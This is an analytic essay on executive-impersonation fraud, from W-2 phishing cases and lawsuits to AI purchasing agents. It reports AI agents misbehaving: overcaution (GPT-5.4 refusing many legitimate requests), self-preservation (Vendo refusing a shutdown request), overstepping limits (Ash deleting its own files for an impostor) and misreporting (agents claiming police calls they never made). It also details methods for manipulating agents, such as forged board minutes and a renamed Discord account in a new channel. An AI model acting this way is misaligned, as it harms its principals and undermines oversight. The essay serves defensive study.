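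Some principals will want a second AI delegate to review the payments the first proposes. If both read the same correspondence, the criminal can persuade both with the same story, especially if they run on the same model. The reviewer would resemble the New York back office only if it worked from the payment order and the bank details on file, without the emails and call transcripts. It would then miss clues in the correspondence, such as a lawyer's odd address, but the criminal would have much less opportunity to persuade it.

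## Payroll records sent to false executives, 2016–2017

In early 2016, criminals posed as executives to obtain employees' W-2 forms rather than payments. Each of these wage and tax statements contains an employee's name, address, income and Social Security number (which identifies Americans for tax and benefits), nearly everything a criminal needs to file a return in that person's name and collect the refund. According to the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service or IRS (2017), the exchange might open with just "Hey, you in today?"

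According to the IRS's *Dangerous W-2 Phishing Scam Evolving*, criminals needed more data to imitate real tax returns as the authorities got better at spotting false ones. This made W-2 forms more valuable to them.

### Snapchat and Seagate

Snapchat, the messaging company, announced in February 2016 that an employee had sent payroll data to someone posing as its chief executive, Evan Spiegel. The email came from an external address, which neither the employee nor the company's security system detected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Caught in a trap* (2016). The reply contained W-2 forms and details of stock option gains for about 700 current and former employees. About 15 minutes later, the employee had second thoughts and asked Spiegel, who had not requested the data, according to PYMNTS's *Snapchat Scammed Out Of Employee Data In A Phishing Expedition*. The employee made the right check,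 but too late to protect the data, whereas banks can sometimes freeze a wire transfer reported that quickly.

Seagate, which makes hard drives, discovered the same fraud on March 1. Someone posing as the chief executive had written to a few employees, and one of them sent the 2015 forms of all current and former US employees. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site, had warned readers about this kind of request a week earlier. Seagate told the site that the fraud affected several thousand people, well under 10,000.

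The criminals may have used the data within two days. Wendy Tran, a former employee, found that someone had filed a federal tax return in her name dated March 3, according to Glancy Prongay & Murray's *First Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2016), which the employees' lawyers filed against Seagate. Tran's data may have come from elsewhere, because she had received a warning about an unrelated data breach in 2015. But the other employees who sued had also found false returns in their names. Two of them found out in mid-April, when they tried to file and the tax authorities already had a return.

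Seagate notified current employees on March 4 and former employees on March 9. If the date on Tran's return is right, even the earlier notice came a day too late for her. Seagate offered employees two years of credit monitoring, which KrebsOnSecurity dismissed as no protection against refund fraud. Telling the IRS was more useful. Seagate told Fortune (2016) that the agency gave the employees' tax accounts extra scrutiny to catch false returns.

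### How many employers sent the forms

The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that about 200 organizations, including businesses, schools, universities and Native American governments, sent their employees' data to fraudsters posing as executives during the 2017 tax season, up from 50 in 2016. The IRS (2018) estimated that the 2017 frauds exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of employees, or on average a thousand or more per employer.

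The IRS received about 900 reports of the scam in 2017, up from slightly over 100 in 2016. These figures include employers that recognized the email and sent nothing. The agency introduced a new reporting process in 2017, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Nobody knows how many employers deleted the email without reporting it, so the figures do not give a success rate.

In several cases, the criminals asked for W-2 forms and then for a wire transfer. An employee who sent the whole workforce's tax records had shown that he believed the false executive and would act on an email.

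### Why information is harder to protect than money

A wire transfer passes through at least one bank and, at larger companies, often a back office. Either can hold the transfer, as the New York investment bank's back office did in 2024. An email with an attachment goes straight to the criminal unless the company's own systems stop it.

A payment's size can trigger a limit or a second approval, but a file with 10,000 tax forms looks much like a file with one. A payroll clerk who needed a signature to send $5,000 could, without one, send out the records of everyone who had worked for the company that year.

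A company that sends payroll records to an impostor still has its own copies, so nothing appears to be missing. The IRS found that some employers did not realize for weeks or months that they had been deceived. A misdirected payment is easier to notice because it leaves a gap in the accounts, and a supplier who has not received the money will complain.

A Social Security number usually stays the same for life, and the company can't get the data back. It can only warn whoever might accept the data from a criminal. For a W-2 form, that is mainly the tax agency, which can block false refunds if the company tells it in time, but there may be nobody to warn about other kinds of information.

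When a company discloses a payroll file, the main victims are often its employees, who had no say in how it handled the file. A false invoice, by contrast, costs the company its own money, which gives it a strong reason to improve its controls.

### The Seagate lawsuit

Suing the company is one way to make it bear more of the loss. Employees and one employee's wife sued Seagate in *Castillo v. Seagate Technology, LLC* (2016), and in September 2016 Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on whether their claims could go ahead.

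The judge found that Seagate had a duty to take reasonable care of information about its employees and their spouses and dependents. Linda Castillo had never worked for Seagate, but her husband had given the company her details for a benefits program, and criminals had filed a joint tax return using both their Social Security numbers. A W-2 form does not include a spouse's number, so either Seagate sent more than the forms or the criminals found hers elsewhere. At that early stage of the case, the judge accepted that it could have come from Seagate.

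He nevertheless dismissed the negligence claim, but allowed the employees to rewrite it. California law generally does not let people recover purely financial losses through negligence claims unless they have a "special relationship" with the defendant. The judge found none, partly because the employees had not shown that Seagate knew about this kind of fraud or should have expected it. That reasoning is in tension with his statement earlier in the ruling that attempts to steal such valuable information were foreseeable.

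The judge allowed the claim for breach of an implied contract to proceed. Seagate had never explicitly promised to protect the data, but the judge found it hard to imagine an employer requiring Social Security numbers without implicitly agreeing to protect them.

Employees also had difficulty proving a loss. For the negligence claim, the judge counted money they had already spent on an accountant or identity protection, but not costs they might incur later.

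The two sides then negotiated the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2017), in which Seagate admitted no liability. Seagate offered two years of identity theft protection to employees, spouses and adult dependents. Each person could also claim up to $3,500 for documented costs, but only after the protection service had refused to pay. The company also agreed to train staff, run simulated phishing exercises and maintain controls on requests for W-2 forms.

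The protection services were worth $5.75 million for about 12,000 employees and relatives, according to *Seagate To Settle Phishing Scam With $5.75M In-Kind Deal* (Dissent, 2017). That is a nominal value of about $480 each. The cost to Seagate could be much lower, since people had to sign up.

### Disclosure or theft: *Curry v. Schletter*

Employees of Schletter, a maker of solar panel mounting systems, had more success at the same stage of their case. In April 2016 the company told them that it had sent their W-2 information to a criminal. The FBI, KrebsOnSecurity and the IRS had published warnings by then. In *Curry v. Schletter Inc* (2018), Judge Martin Reidinger of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina allowed most of the claims to proceed.

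The most unusual claim relied on North Carolina's Identity Theft Protection Act. The law bars a business from intentionally making someone's Social Security number available to the general public. It also bars a business from intentionally disclosing the number to a third party without written consent if the business knows, or could have found out with reasonable diligence, that the third party has no legitimate purpose for it.

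Schletter argued that it had never intended to give the numbers to the public. The judge rejected this because an employee had chosen to answer an email and attach an unencrypted file. He called the incident a "data disclosure" and not a data breach, since nobody had broken into Schletter's computers and taken the data. The criminal's lie about his identity did not, in the judge's view, make the reply unintentional. The judge cited a ruling on a similar Virginia law, under which a sender needs to intend only the communication, not the harm that follows.

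He also accepted that sending the numbers to one criminal might make them available to the general public, since nobody knew how many people were behind the email or whom they had told. This part of the reasoning is a stretch, but at that stage he only had to decide whether the claim was plausible.

The distinction affects damages. Ellis & Winters' *A North Carolina Federal Court Allows a Treble Damages Claim* explains that a violation of the identity theft law is automatically a violation of North Carolina's unfair trade practices law, which allows treble damages (three times the proven loss). A company could therefore owe more if its clerk was deceived than if a hacker broke in. This makes some sense, because a company has more control over what its staff send out than over what a hacker does.

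In 2023, a federal judge in Kentucky interpreted the same law differently in *Savidge v. Pharm-Save*. An employee had sent W-2 forms to someone posing as the company's treasurer. The judge found that she had not intentionally disclosed them to a third party, because she believed she was sending them to a colleague. According to Ellis & Winters' *Phishing Scheme and Identity Theft*, the judge also applied an exception for administrative purposes, even though the purpose was based on a mistake.

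The two judges disagreed over what the sender must intend. Reidinger required only that the sender intend to send the file. The Kentucky judge also required that the sender intend it for an outsider, which almost no victim of executive impersonation does. The "reasonable diligence" wording gives Reidinger's reading some support, because it suggests that the law covers careless companies as well as dishonest ones. But it could also refer to a company that knows it is dealing with an outsider and fails to ask why he wants the data. The Kentucky judge had the advantage of ruling after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas Reidinger had to assume that the employees' allegations were true. Neither ruling binds North Carolina's courts.

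Treble damages also require a loss to multiply. In *Dougherty v. Bojangles Rests., Inc* (Earp, 2026), a North Carolina judge considered a suit by nine former employees of a restaurant chain that hackers had broken into in 2024. Only one alleged that he had lost money through misuse of his data, and the amount was $80, or $240 when trebled. The threat to an employer comes from the number of employees who might claim.

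### A delegate asked for a price limit or a customer list

An AI delegate that answers someone posing as its superior would be making a disclosure in Reidinger's sense, because it has permission to read the information and deliberately composes and sends the reply, without anyone breaking into the system. On the Kentucky reading, a court would have to ask who the delegate thought the recipient was. That is an odd question to ask about software, but the delegate's records might help answer it.

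Suppose a company tells its AI delegate to buy laptops for up to $900 each. Someone at the supplier, posing as the company's purchasing director, asks the delegate for its limit. The delegate tells him, and the supplier, which might have settled for $800, now holds out for $895. Payment controls don't flag the purchase, because the company is paying a real supplier for real laptops at a price it approved. The company may simply conclude that laptops have become more expensive. Even if delegates rarely reveal their limits in tests, a single disclosure is enough to cause this kind of loss.

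A customer list is closer to a payroll file. Its disclosure can harm people who never dealt with the delegate, and a criminal can use it to choose targets for false invoices. The company may also lose business to a competitor and have to argue over whether the list is still a trade secret. But because the list consists of many records, software can detect when an unusual number are being sent out.

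### Controls on disclosure

The most reliable control is to limit what each person or delegate can read. The false chief executive at Seagate wrote to several employees and needed only one to comply, so each additional person with access increased his chance of success. The IRS advised employers to limit the number of staff who handle W-2 requests. Similarly, a delegate that negotiates with suppliers does not need the customer list and cannot disclose it if it has never had access.

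A price limit is more difficult because the delegate needs it to negotiate. The company could keep the limit in separate software that reports only whether an offer is acceptable. A supplier could still discover the limit by getting the delegate to test one price after another, so the software should also restrict the number of attempts.

Companies can also decide in advance who may receive each kind of information, much as they keep approved bank details for suppliers. Schletter's employees complained that the company had not properly trained its staff to send such files securely and only to known recipients. Software can enforce such a rule without relying on training. With one in place, Snapchat's mail system could have refused to send payroll data to an external address. It is better still to keep the forms in the payroll system and have executives log in to see them. Logging in takes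 a real chief executive a minute or two, and it stops an impostor from getting the forms even if he has convinced the clerk. The software that sends an AI delegate's messages should enforce the list of recipients, because a criminal might persuade the delegate to add a name. The list won't help if the criminal has taken over an approved recipient's mailbox.

A volume cap replaces a payment limit by restricting how many records can be sent instead of how many dollars. An employee may need his own W-2 form, but hardly anyone needs everybody's. The cap should count records sent to all recipients over several weeks, because otherwise a criminal could ask for twenty at a time. A volume cap can't keep a price limit from being disclosed, because the limit is a single number.

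Callback verification and dual approval work for files as well as payments, if they happen before the file is sent. A company can also hold large files for half an hour before sending them. At Snapchat, that would have given the employee time to speak to Spiegel and cancel the email.

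## Forged board minutes shown to an AI shopkeeper at the Wall Street Journal

In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists used forged company papers to overrule the AI agents running a vending machine in their newsroom. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had set up the business with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real shops. The agent in charge, Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. This made it an AI delegate, and the journalists were counterparties who wanted its goods for as little as possible.

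### The shop and its agents

Claudius had started earlier that year in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where staff soon talked it into giving discounts and free goods. It ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in this first phase. In the second, Anthropic switched it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Weekly losses became rare. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees seemed to be tiring of trying to trick Claudius, so the company took it to a newsroom, an environment Anthropic would not control.

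The journalists tested the setups from both phases. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius began with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers. Staff requested items by Slack message. At first a person had to approve each purchase, but later Claudius could place orders of up to $80 on its own. The second version added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. In Anthropic's office, Seymour had told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

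### From a promotion to a boardroom coup

Claudius at first told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It became easier to persuade once about 70 journalists had access to the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged 140 messages with it and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours when everything in the machine would be free. The journalists had urged Claudius to embrace its "communist roots", according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

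Long had persuaded Claudius that free goods were an interesting experiment, without making a false claim of authority. One of her colleagues then told Claudius that charging for goods at any time was against Wall Street Journal policy, and prices fell to zero again. Claudius took the word of a customer who stood to gain from the rule, and concluded that it had no choice. The employees in the SEC's cases had made a similar mistake when they took an email as proof of an executive's approval.

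Claudius also bought wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation it had said it would never order, and gave them all away. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 cap, so unless the cap failed, a person must have approved the order. That person may have approved it to see what would happen next, which a company's finance department would not do.

Seymour Cash then stopped the free promotion, so the journalists invoked a higher authority. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that one of them produced a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one) whose mission was to spread fun among the newspaper's staff. Long gave Claudius forged papers showing that "the board" had suspended Seymour's power to make decisions and halted all for-profit vending. Seymour resisted for a while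 and then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* says both agents accepted the forgeries as legitimate.

The two forgeries supported each other. Free snacks no longer looked like a failure if the company existed to make journalists happy, and objections from Seymour, the chief executive, no longer counted if the board had suspended it. Seymour also could not easily dispute the minutes, because a chief executive might well protest a real suspension too.

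Long did not have to pose as a director because the forged papers supplied the authority she lacked, so checking her identity would not have exposed the deception. Like Meijer at Pathé, Claudius needed to check the story with someone other than the person telling it.

The experiment ended after three weeks with Claudius about $1,000 in debt, according to Wilkins, or slightly more, according to PYMNTS. Either figure would mean it had also lost its starting $1,000, for a total loss of around $2,000. Slashdot's headline gives only "hundreds", so the exact amount is uncertain. The size of the loss matters less than how easily the journalists removed the main safeguard, using documents that anyone can make on an office computer.

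### How customers could change who was in charge

Claudius had already mistaken a customer for its boss in Anthropic's office. Staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive agent, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organization had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the post. Anthropic wrote that the people running the project had to take control back and give it to Seymour Cash.

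Nobody forged anything in this case, and the colleague's only false claim was about the number of votes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes an agent in another of the company's shops that went further, also without any forgery, by creating its own board of directors and appointing a trusted customer as chairman. Blockworks adds that Claudius agreed in the newsroom to replace Seymour with a journalist, though the other accounts of the test do not mention this.

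These agents were not rebellious. In one shop, two agents worked for months under a third, the chief executive, and Andon Labs never saw either of them try to overrule or sidestep it. The journalists could use Claudius's obedience by changing its beliefs about who its superiors were, so they did not have to persuade it to disobey.

A company's clerk usually learns who the chief executive is from many sources, such as a contract, a website and colleagues, so one odd message will not change his mind. Claudius apparently treated the chief executive's identity as open to discussion with customers. A principal can settle the question by keeping the list of officers, and the procedure for changing it, in a record that the delegate can read but not edit. Claudius could then have treated the board minutes as a request to change the list and passed the request to the people who controlled it.

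### An approver built on the same model

Anthropic had introduced Seymour Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving things away, and discounts did fall by about 80 percent, while the number of free items halved. Seymour also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient financial treatment of customers, but it granted such requests about eight times as often.

A manager with sensible staff will approve most of what they propose, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show poor management. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so some of the leniency had just moved there from discounts. Refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, and attributed more of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius research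 prices and delivery times before quoting them.

The two agents also overlooked the same things. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Many human managers would have missed that too, but a human manager and a human shopkeeper might at least have had different gaps in their knowledge. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thought it unsurprising that they shared many deficiencies and blind spots.

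Unlike the subordinates who approved payments at one of the SEC's nine companies, Seymour outranked Claudius, the agent whose requests it reviewed, and could refuse them. It was a weak approver because it shared Claudius's judgment, not because it feared its boss.

In the newsroom test, however, Seymour did stop the free promotion that Claudius had started, so different instructions made two copies of the same model behave differently for a time. They agreed again once both had accepted the forged papers. This may have been because they shared a model or because they saw the same evidence, which might also have fooled a human chief executive who knew only what the papers contained. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have had to run Claudius under a chief executive built on another company's model and show both agents the same minutes.

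### Why the agents gave way

Blockworks reports that Anthropic suggested Claudius may have unraveled because its context window filled up. The context window is the limited amount of text a language model can take in at a time, and the full history of the shop would have exceeded it. Claudius's reversal over the PlayStation fits this explanation, since it was firm early on and weak later. But longer conversations also gave the journalists more attempts, which could explain the reversal too. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by showing the same forged minutes to a newly started agent and to one that had been trading for weeks.

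For the second phase, Anthropic had not added new guardrails or classifiers (programs that screen text for attempts to persuade a model to break its rules). A classifier might have caught the plea to return to communism. Forged minutes are harder to catch because a competent forger copies the wording of real ones, and a classifier strict enough to block them would probably also block some genuine board instructions.

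Anthropic suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This explains the discounts well but the forged minutes less well, because a delegate that cared nothing for its customers' happiness might still obey an order from its board. According to Blockworks, Andon Labs later found newer Claude models forming price cartels and deceiving competitors in simulated markets. Such models may be much harder to talk into giving away snacks, but there is no reason to expect them to be less obedient to their owners, and a forged board order exploits that obedience.

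In an earlier fraud, an agent was deceived because it lacked information. Some people made a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs had designed the Slack connection to show the agent only users' names, so it could not distinguish two users with the same name. A more intelligent model would have had much the same difficulty. The fraud failed because a person still had to make the final purchase, and nobody did.

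That was impersonation in the ordinary sense, and the human check stopped it even though the agent had agreed to the deal. Andon Labs decided to keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it could be confident in both the models and its own controls. The person didn't need to be better than the agent at spotting impostors, because someone asked to order MacBooks for resale at $5 would notice the price.

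Agents in these shops could also ask Andon Labs for advice. One agent had started a "happy hour" with everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and had taken orders that would have cost about $493,000 to fill, against revenue of $40. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and ended up canceling the orders. A similar message about the board minutes should have exposed the forgery almost immediately. But the agent wrote only after a person had questioned the numbers, and people are less likely to do that when forged minutes make free goods official. A fixed rule that the agent must message its principal about any change to the chief executive's powers would have covered the forged minutes.

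### A forged letter at Fortune

A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better against a forgery. Its job was to buy essential items for attendees of a conference for chief operating officers in June 2026. Before the conference, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break the agent. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

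The refusal is encouraging, but it may have had little to do with the letter. Staff had been asking Vendo for firearms, marijuana and edible insects, all of which it refused. After the letter failed, Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said he was relieved that illegal goods were not so easy to get from an AI. This suggests the letter supported a request for something Vendo would not have bought on anyone's orders. A criminal would attach his forgery to a request that looks routine, such as a new bank account for the hotel. Vendo's refusal does not show how it would have handled such a request.

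Even if Vendo did recognize the forgery, one attempt reveals little about how often it would do so. An agent that fell for half of all forged letters would still reject a single letter half the time, so Vendo may have been more gullible than its record suggests. Claudius may have been less gullible than its losses suggest, because the journalists in the newsroom test could keep trying until something worked. If 70 people each made one independent attempt with a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88 percent. Only repeated tests under the same conditions can show how often such attempts succeed.

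The two trials also differed in too many ways for a comparison to measure progress between models. Fortune (2026) described Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude but gave no version number. Vendo had fewer people to deal with, a narrower job and probably different instructions, any of which could have made it harder to deceive. The Fortune test does show that an official-looking letter with the right names on it does not always persuade such an agent.

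Better business results are not good evidence of resistance to fraud either. In the second phase at Anthropic, Claudius was much better at honest business but still an easy target for colleagues who set out to trick it. The same caution applies to Petersson's remark at the conference that he did not think humans could do much better than his agents at running a vending machine. Vendo's records were also unreliable. Overwhelmed by dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as obtained when they were not, and bought everything the night before the conference. A company that relied on such records to discover a fraud could be misled by them.

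Refusing forged orders is useful only if the delegate still obeys genuine ones. A Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a human, and Vendo refused. If the employee had no right to order this, Vendo was correct to refuse, and Claudius should have done the same when a customer tried to depose its chief executive. If the employee did have the right, Vendo disobeyed its principal on a matter where obedience is especially important. A tester could check whether Vendo can tell genuine orders from forged ones by giving it one of each, both for something it is allowed to do.

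## Tests in which strangers pose as an AI agent's owner or colleague

In February 2026, researchers described how a stranger gained control of an AI agent by using its owner's name. This was simpler than the takeover of the newsroom vending machine, in which journalists forged documents but did not pose as the machine's owners.

### One false name in two channels

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers try to break a group of agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to files, messaging accounts and long-term memory. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual computer and an account on Discord, a chat service.

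One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed the display name on the same Discord account to "Chris" and tried again. Discord gives each account an ID that stays the same when the name changes, so Ash noticed the discrepancy and refused again.

Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity, and followed an order to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of the people it dealt with. The researcher also renamed the agent and changed who had administrative access to it.

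The account had the same ID in both channels. In the first, Ash had seen that ID under two names, which exposed the deception. In the second, it saw only one name and apparently had no record of the real Chris's ID. A permanent ID is useful only if the agent has the correct one on file to compare it with.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. This could have stopped the takeover, but it works only on services that have such IDs. The agent would also have to be unable to change the stored ID. These agents could edit their own instructions, so an impostor who got past the check once could have told the agent to replace it.

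After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash send everyone on its mailing list a false warning that a man was dangerous. Within minutes, recipients were asking her about it.

A fixed ID identifies an account, not the person using it. A researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him, but they checked by messaging Andy's Discord account, and a thief in control of it would have given the same reassuring answer. They also took each other's agreement as support, although both relied on that same account. They rejected the other proof he offered, such as a photograph, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have regained their trust either. Callback verification by telephone would not have depended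 on either account.

Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one of them found the weakness in private channels. The study therefore shows that such a takeover was possible, but not how often one would succeed.

### Fraud cases turned into 320 tasks

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how often impersonators deceive AI agents. Its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, are based on documented fraud cases and were built with advice from anti-fraud specialists. In each task, an AI agent handles a user's simulated apps for payments, shopping, work and other parts of daily life. Another AI model plays a criminal who poses as someone the user trusts and can only send messages. The criminal succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized transfer or gives away sensitive information.

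All 11 standard models failed some of the Chinese tasks. The criminal succeeded in 16.9 percent of them against GPT-6 and in 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The average was about 54 percent. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, the rates ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 percent.

The workplace tasks are the closest to BEC. In Chinese they were the hardest tasks for the criminal, who succeeded in 31.7 percent of them, compared with 65 percent in English. He et al. attribute such differences to language and culture, but they designed the two sets of tasks independently, so the English workplace frauds may have been more convincing.

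On average, the agents verified only about one in seven of the criminal's claims that the testers expected them to check. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, nearly a third, but the criminal still succeeded against it in 75 percent of tasks. GPT-6 checked fewer than average but was the safest model, apparently because it was generally cautious.

That kind of caution can make an agent less useful. GPT-5.4 refused 45 percent of legitimate requests from real contacts. With extra safety instructions, it gave way in only 0.6 percent of the Chinese attacks but refused 55 percent of legitimate requests.

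Some agents also reported actions they had not taken, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false claims in the 160 Chinese tasks. A company that relies on callback verification should therefore check the telephone records for the call, because the delegate's word is not good evidence that it called.

The tasks have four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the agent can contact relatives or others who will truthfully deny the criminal's story. At the third level it can't reach them, and at the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the story. The criminal succeeded much more often at the third level, which He and colleagues take as evidence that being able to verify is the main defense. But the criminal also knows much more about the user at that level, which could explain part of the increase. At the fourth level, some agents rightly tried to verify the story,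 heard an accomplice confirm it and proceeded with more confidence. The fake lawyers in the New York scheme had the same effect on employees.

Resistance to impersonation and resistance to prompt injection turned out to be different abilities. When the criminal added prompt injection to his messages, his success rate against GPT-6 rose from 16.9 to 42.5 percent. Against Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 35 to 15.6 percent, apparently because the injected text made the agent more cautious. A company that chooses a delegate because it did well in prompt injection tests could therefore still get one that believes a stranger with a plausible story.

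### Emails from apparent colleagues

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office jobs. Each of the 120 cases gives an agent ordinary work in finance, law, healthcare, software or IT operations, and places one piece of hostile content where the agent will come across it. In a third of the cases, that content is an email from an apparently trusted sender. The researchers ran every case three times on each of seven combinations of model and agent software, 2,520 trials in all, and counted the majority result of the three runs.

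The email attacks succeeded in 60.5 percent of cases on average, with wide differences:

| Model | Agent software | Successful email attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 75.0% |

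Developers have since released newer versions of all five models, so the ranking matters less than how widely the results varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model on one kind of agent software but less safe than two of its rivals on another. A company that changes the software around its delegate should retest the delegate, even if the model stays the same.

The agent's trust depended heavily on names. The researchers planted five secrets in each of eight cases and used emails from colleagues whose names the agent already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed all 40. When the researchers changed only the names, replacing them with job titles, it disclosed 19. The agent was only recognizing a name, as Ash did, though Wei and colleagues describe this as identity verification.

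The impersonator's claimed rank mattered less than might be expected. In one case, a false treasurer obtained information that a false chief financial officer did not. The researchers concluded that agents consider whether someone in that job would plausibly make that request. This would help against a false chief executive who suddenly wants to buy a company in Dubai, but not against someone who poses as a supplier or uses a colleague's hacked account to ask for something routine.

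Longer working relationships made the agents easier to deceive. In a sample of eight finance cases, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50 percent of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5 percent of the time in 64-turn conversations. The researchers think the agent becomes more willing to follow its apparent colleagues as it learns how the team works. A delegate that has paid invoices for months would have far more history with its team than the agents in these tests had.

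Agents sometimes checked a claim against other records. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read an instruction on a web page to change an entry in a deployment log, it checked the log, the team's chat messages and its email, found nothing to support the change, and left the entry alone. When a similar page contained only a claim that two records did not match, the agent accepted the claim without checking and included it in a report to a vice president. Both pages were alerts, not payment requests, but a supplier's notice of a new bank account can also look like plain information. A delegate therefore needs a rule to check any change to payment details, whether or not the message includes an instruction.

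### Attacks that software wrote

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also automated the attacker. Software revised each attack up to ten times, stopping if the attack worked on a trial agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on eight other combinations of model and agent software.

In 1,998 tasks, the attacker was a third party who planted false content where the agent would find it, and the attacks succeeded 17.7 to 55.7 percent of the time, depending on the agent. In another 1,878 tasks, the attacker gave the agent orders as its user and succeeded 26.9 to 59.6 percent of the time. The two sets of tasks had different goals, so they are not strictly comparable, but attacks on seven of the eight agents succeeded more often when the attacker was the user. An impostor gains the same advantage if the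 agent accepts him as its principal.

In the tasks on Mac computers, the attacker regularly claimed institutional authority, for example by citing a supposed security audit. Chen and colleagues suggest that three of the four kinds of agent software they tested can resist such claims fairly well when the claims come from a third party. False evidence of the user's approval could be more effective. In one example, an agent read a fake email thread, inferred that its user had agreed, and sent confidential customer data to the attacker.

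Results varied even more in finance than overall. Third-party attacks succeeded in 7.1 percent of finance tasks against Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 60 percent against Google's agent software, running Gemini 3 Pro.

Chen and colleagues used attacks that had already succeeded once, and Wei and colleagues refined theirs against leading models, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary fraudulent email would work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts every attempt in a public competition, including clumsy ones. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded in 0.5 to 8.5 percent of them, depending on the model. The competition covered prompt injection in general, not just impersonation, and contestants also had to hide the attack from the user, which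 made success harder. Even a 0.5 percent success rate could be profitable for a criminal who sends hundreds of thousands of emails.

### Whether agents can ever be fully resistant

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Developers usually try to separate instructions from data, so that an agent obeys its user and treats an email only as information. But an email can state that the department head has approved a refund without instructing the agent to do anything. Whether the agent should then issue the refund depends on whether the statement is true. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore real approvals. The paper counts false claims of this kind as prompt injection.

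Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, to an agent's actions. The theory holds that whether information may properly pass from one party to another depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. A criminal can lie to the agent about any of these, such as by faking the sender or an approval, to make an improper action seem proper.

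In the proof, a delegate receives notice of a supplier's new bank account. The supplier sent it in one situation and a criminal sent it in the other, but everything the delegate can see, including the results of any checks, is the same in both. The delegate must therefore pay the new account with the same probability, p, in both situations. Its chance of paying the criminal is p, and its chance of refusing the real supplier is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. Refusing every such notice would avoid paying criminals, but it would also prevent suppliers from changing banks.

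The proof is correct, but it applies only when the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that some deployments may have no such pairs, and that a trusted check can tell the two situations apart. Calling the supplier's number on file would often be enough. Checking a signed mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what a principal has allowed a delegate to buy or pay, might also work.

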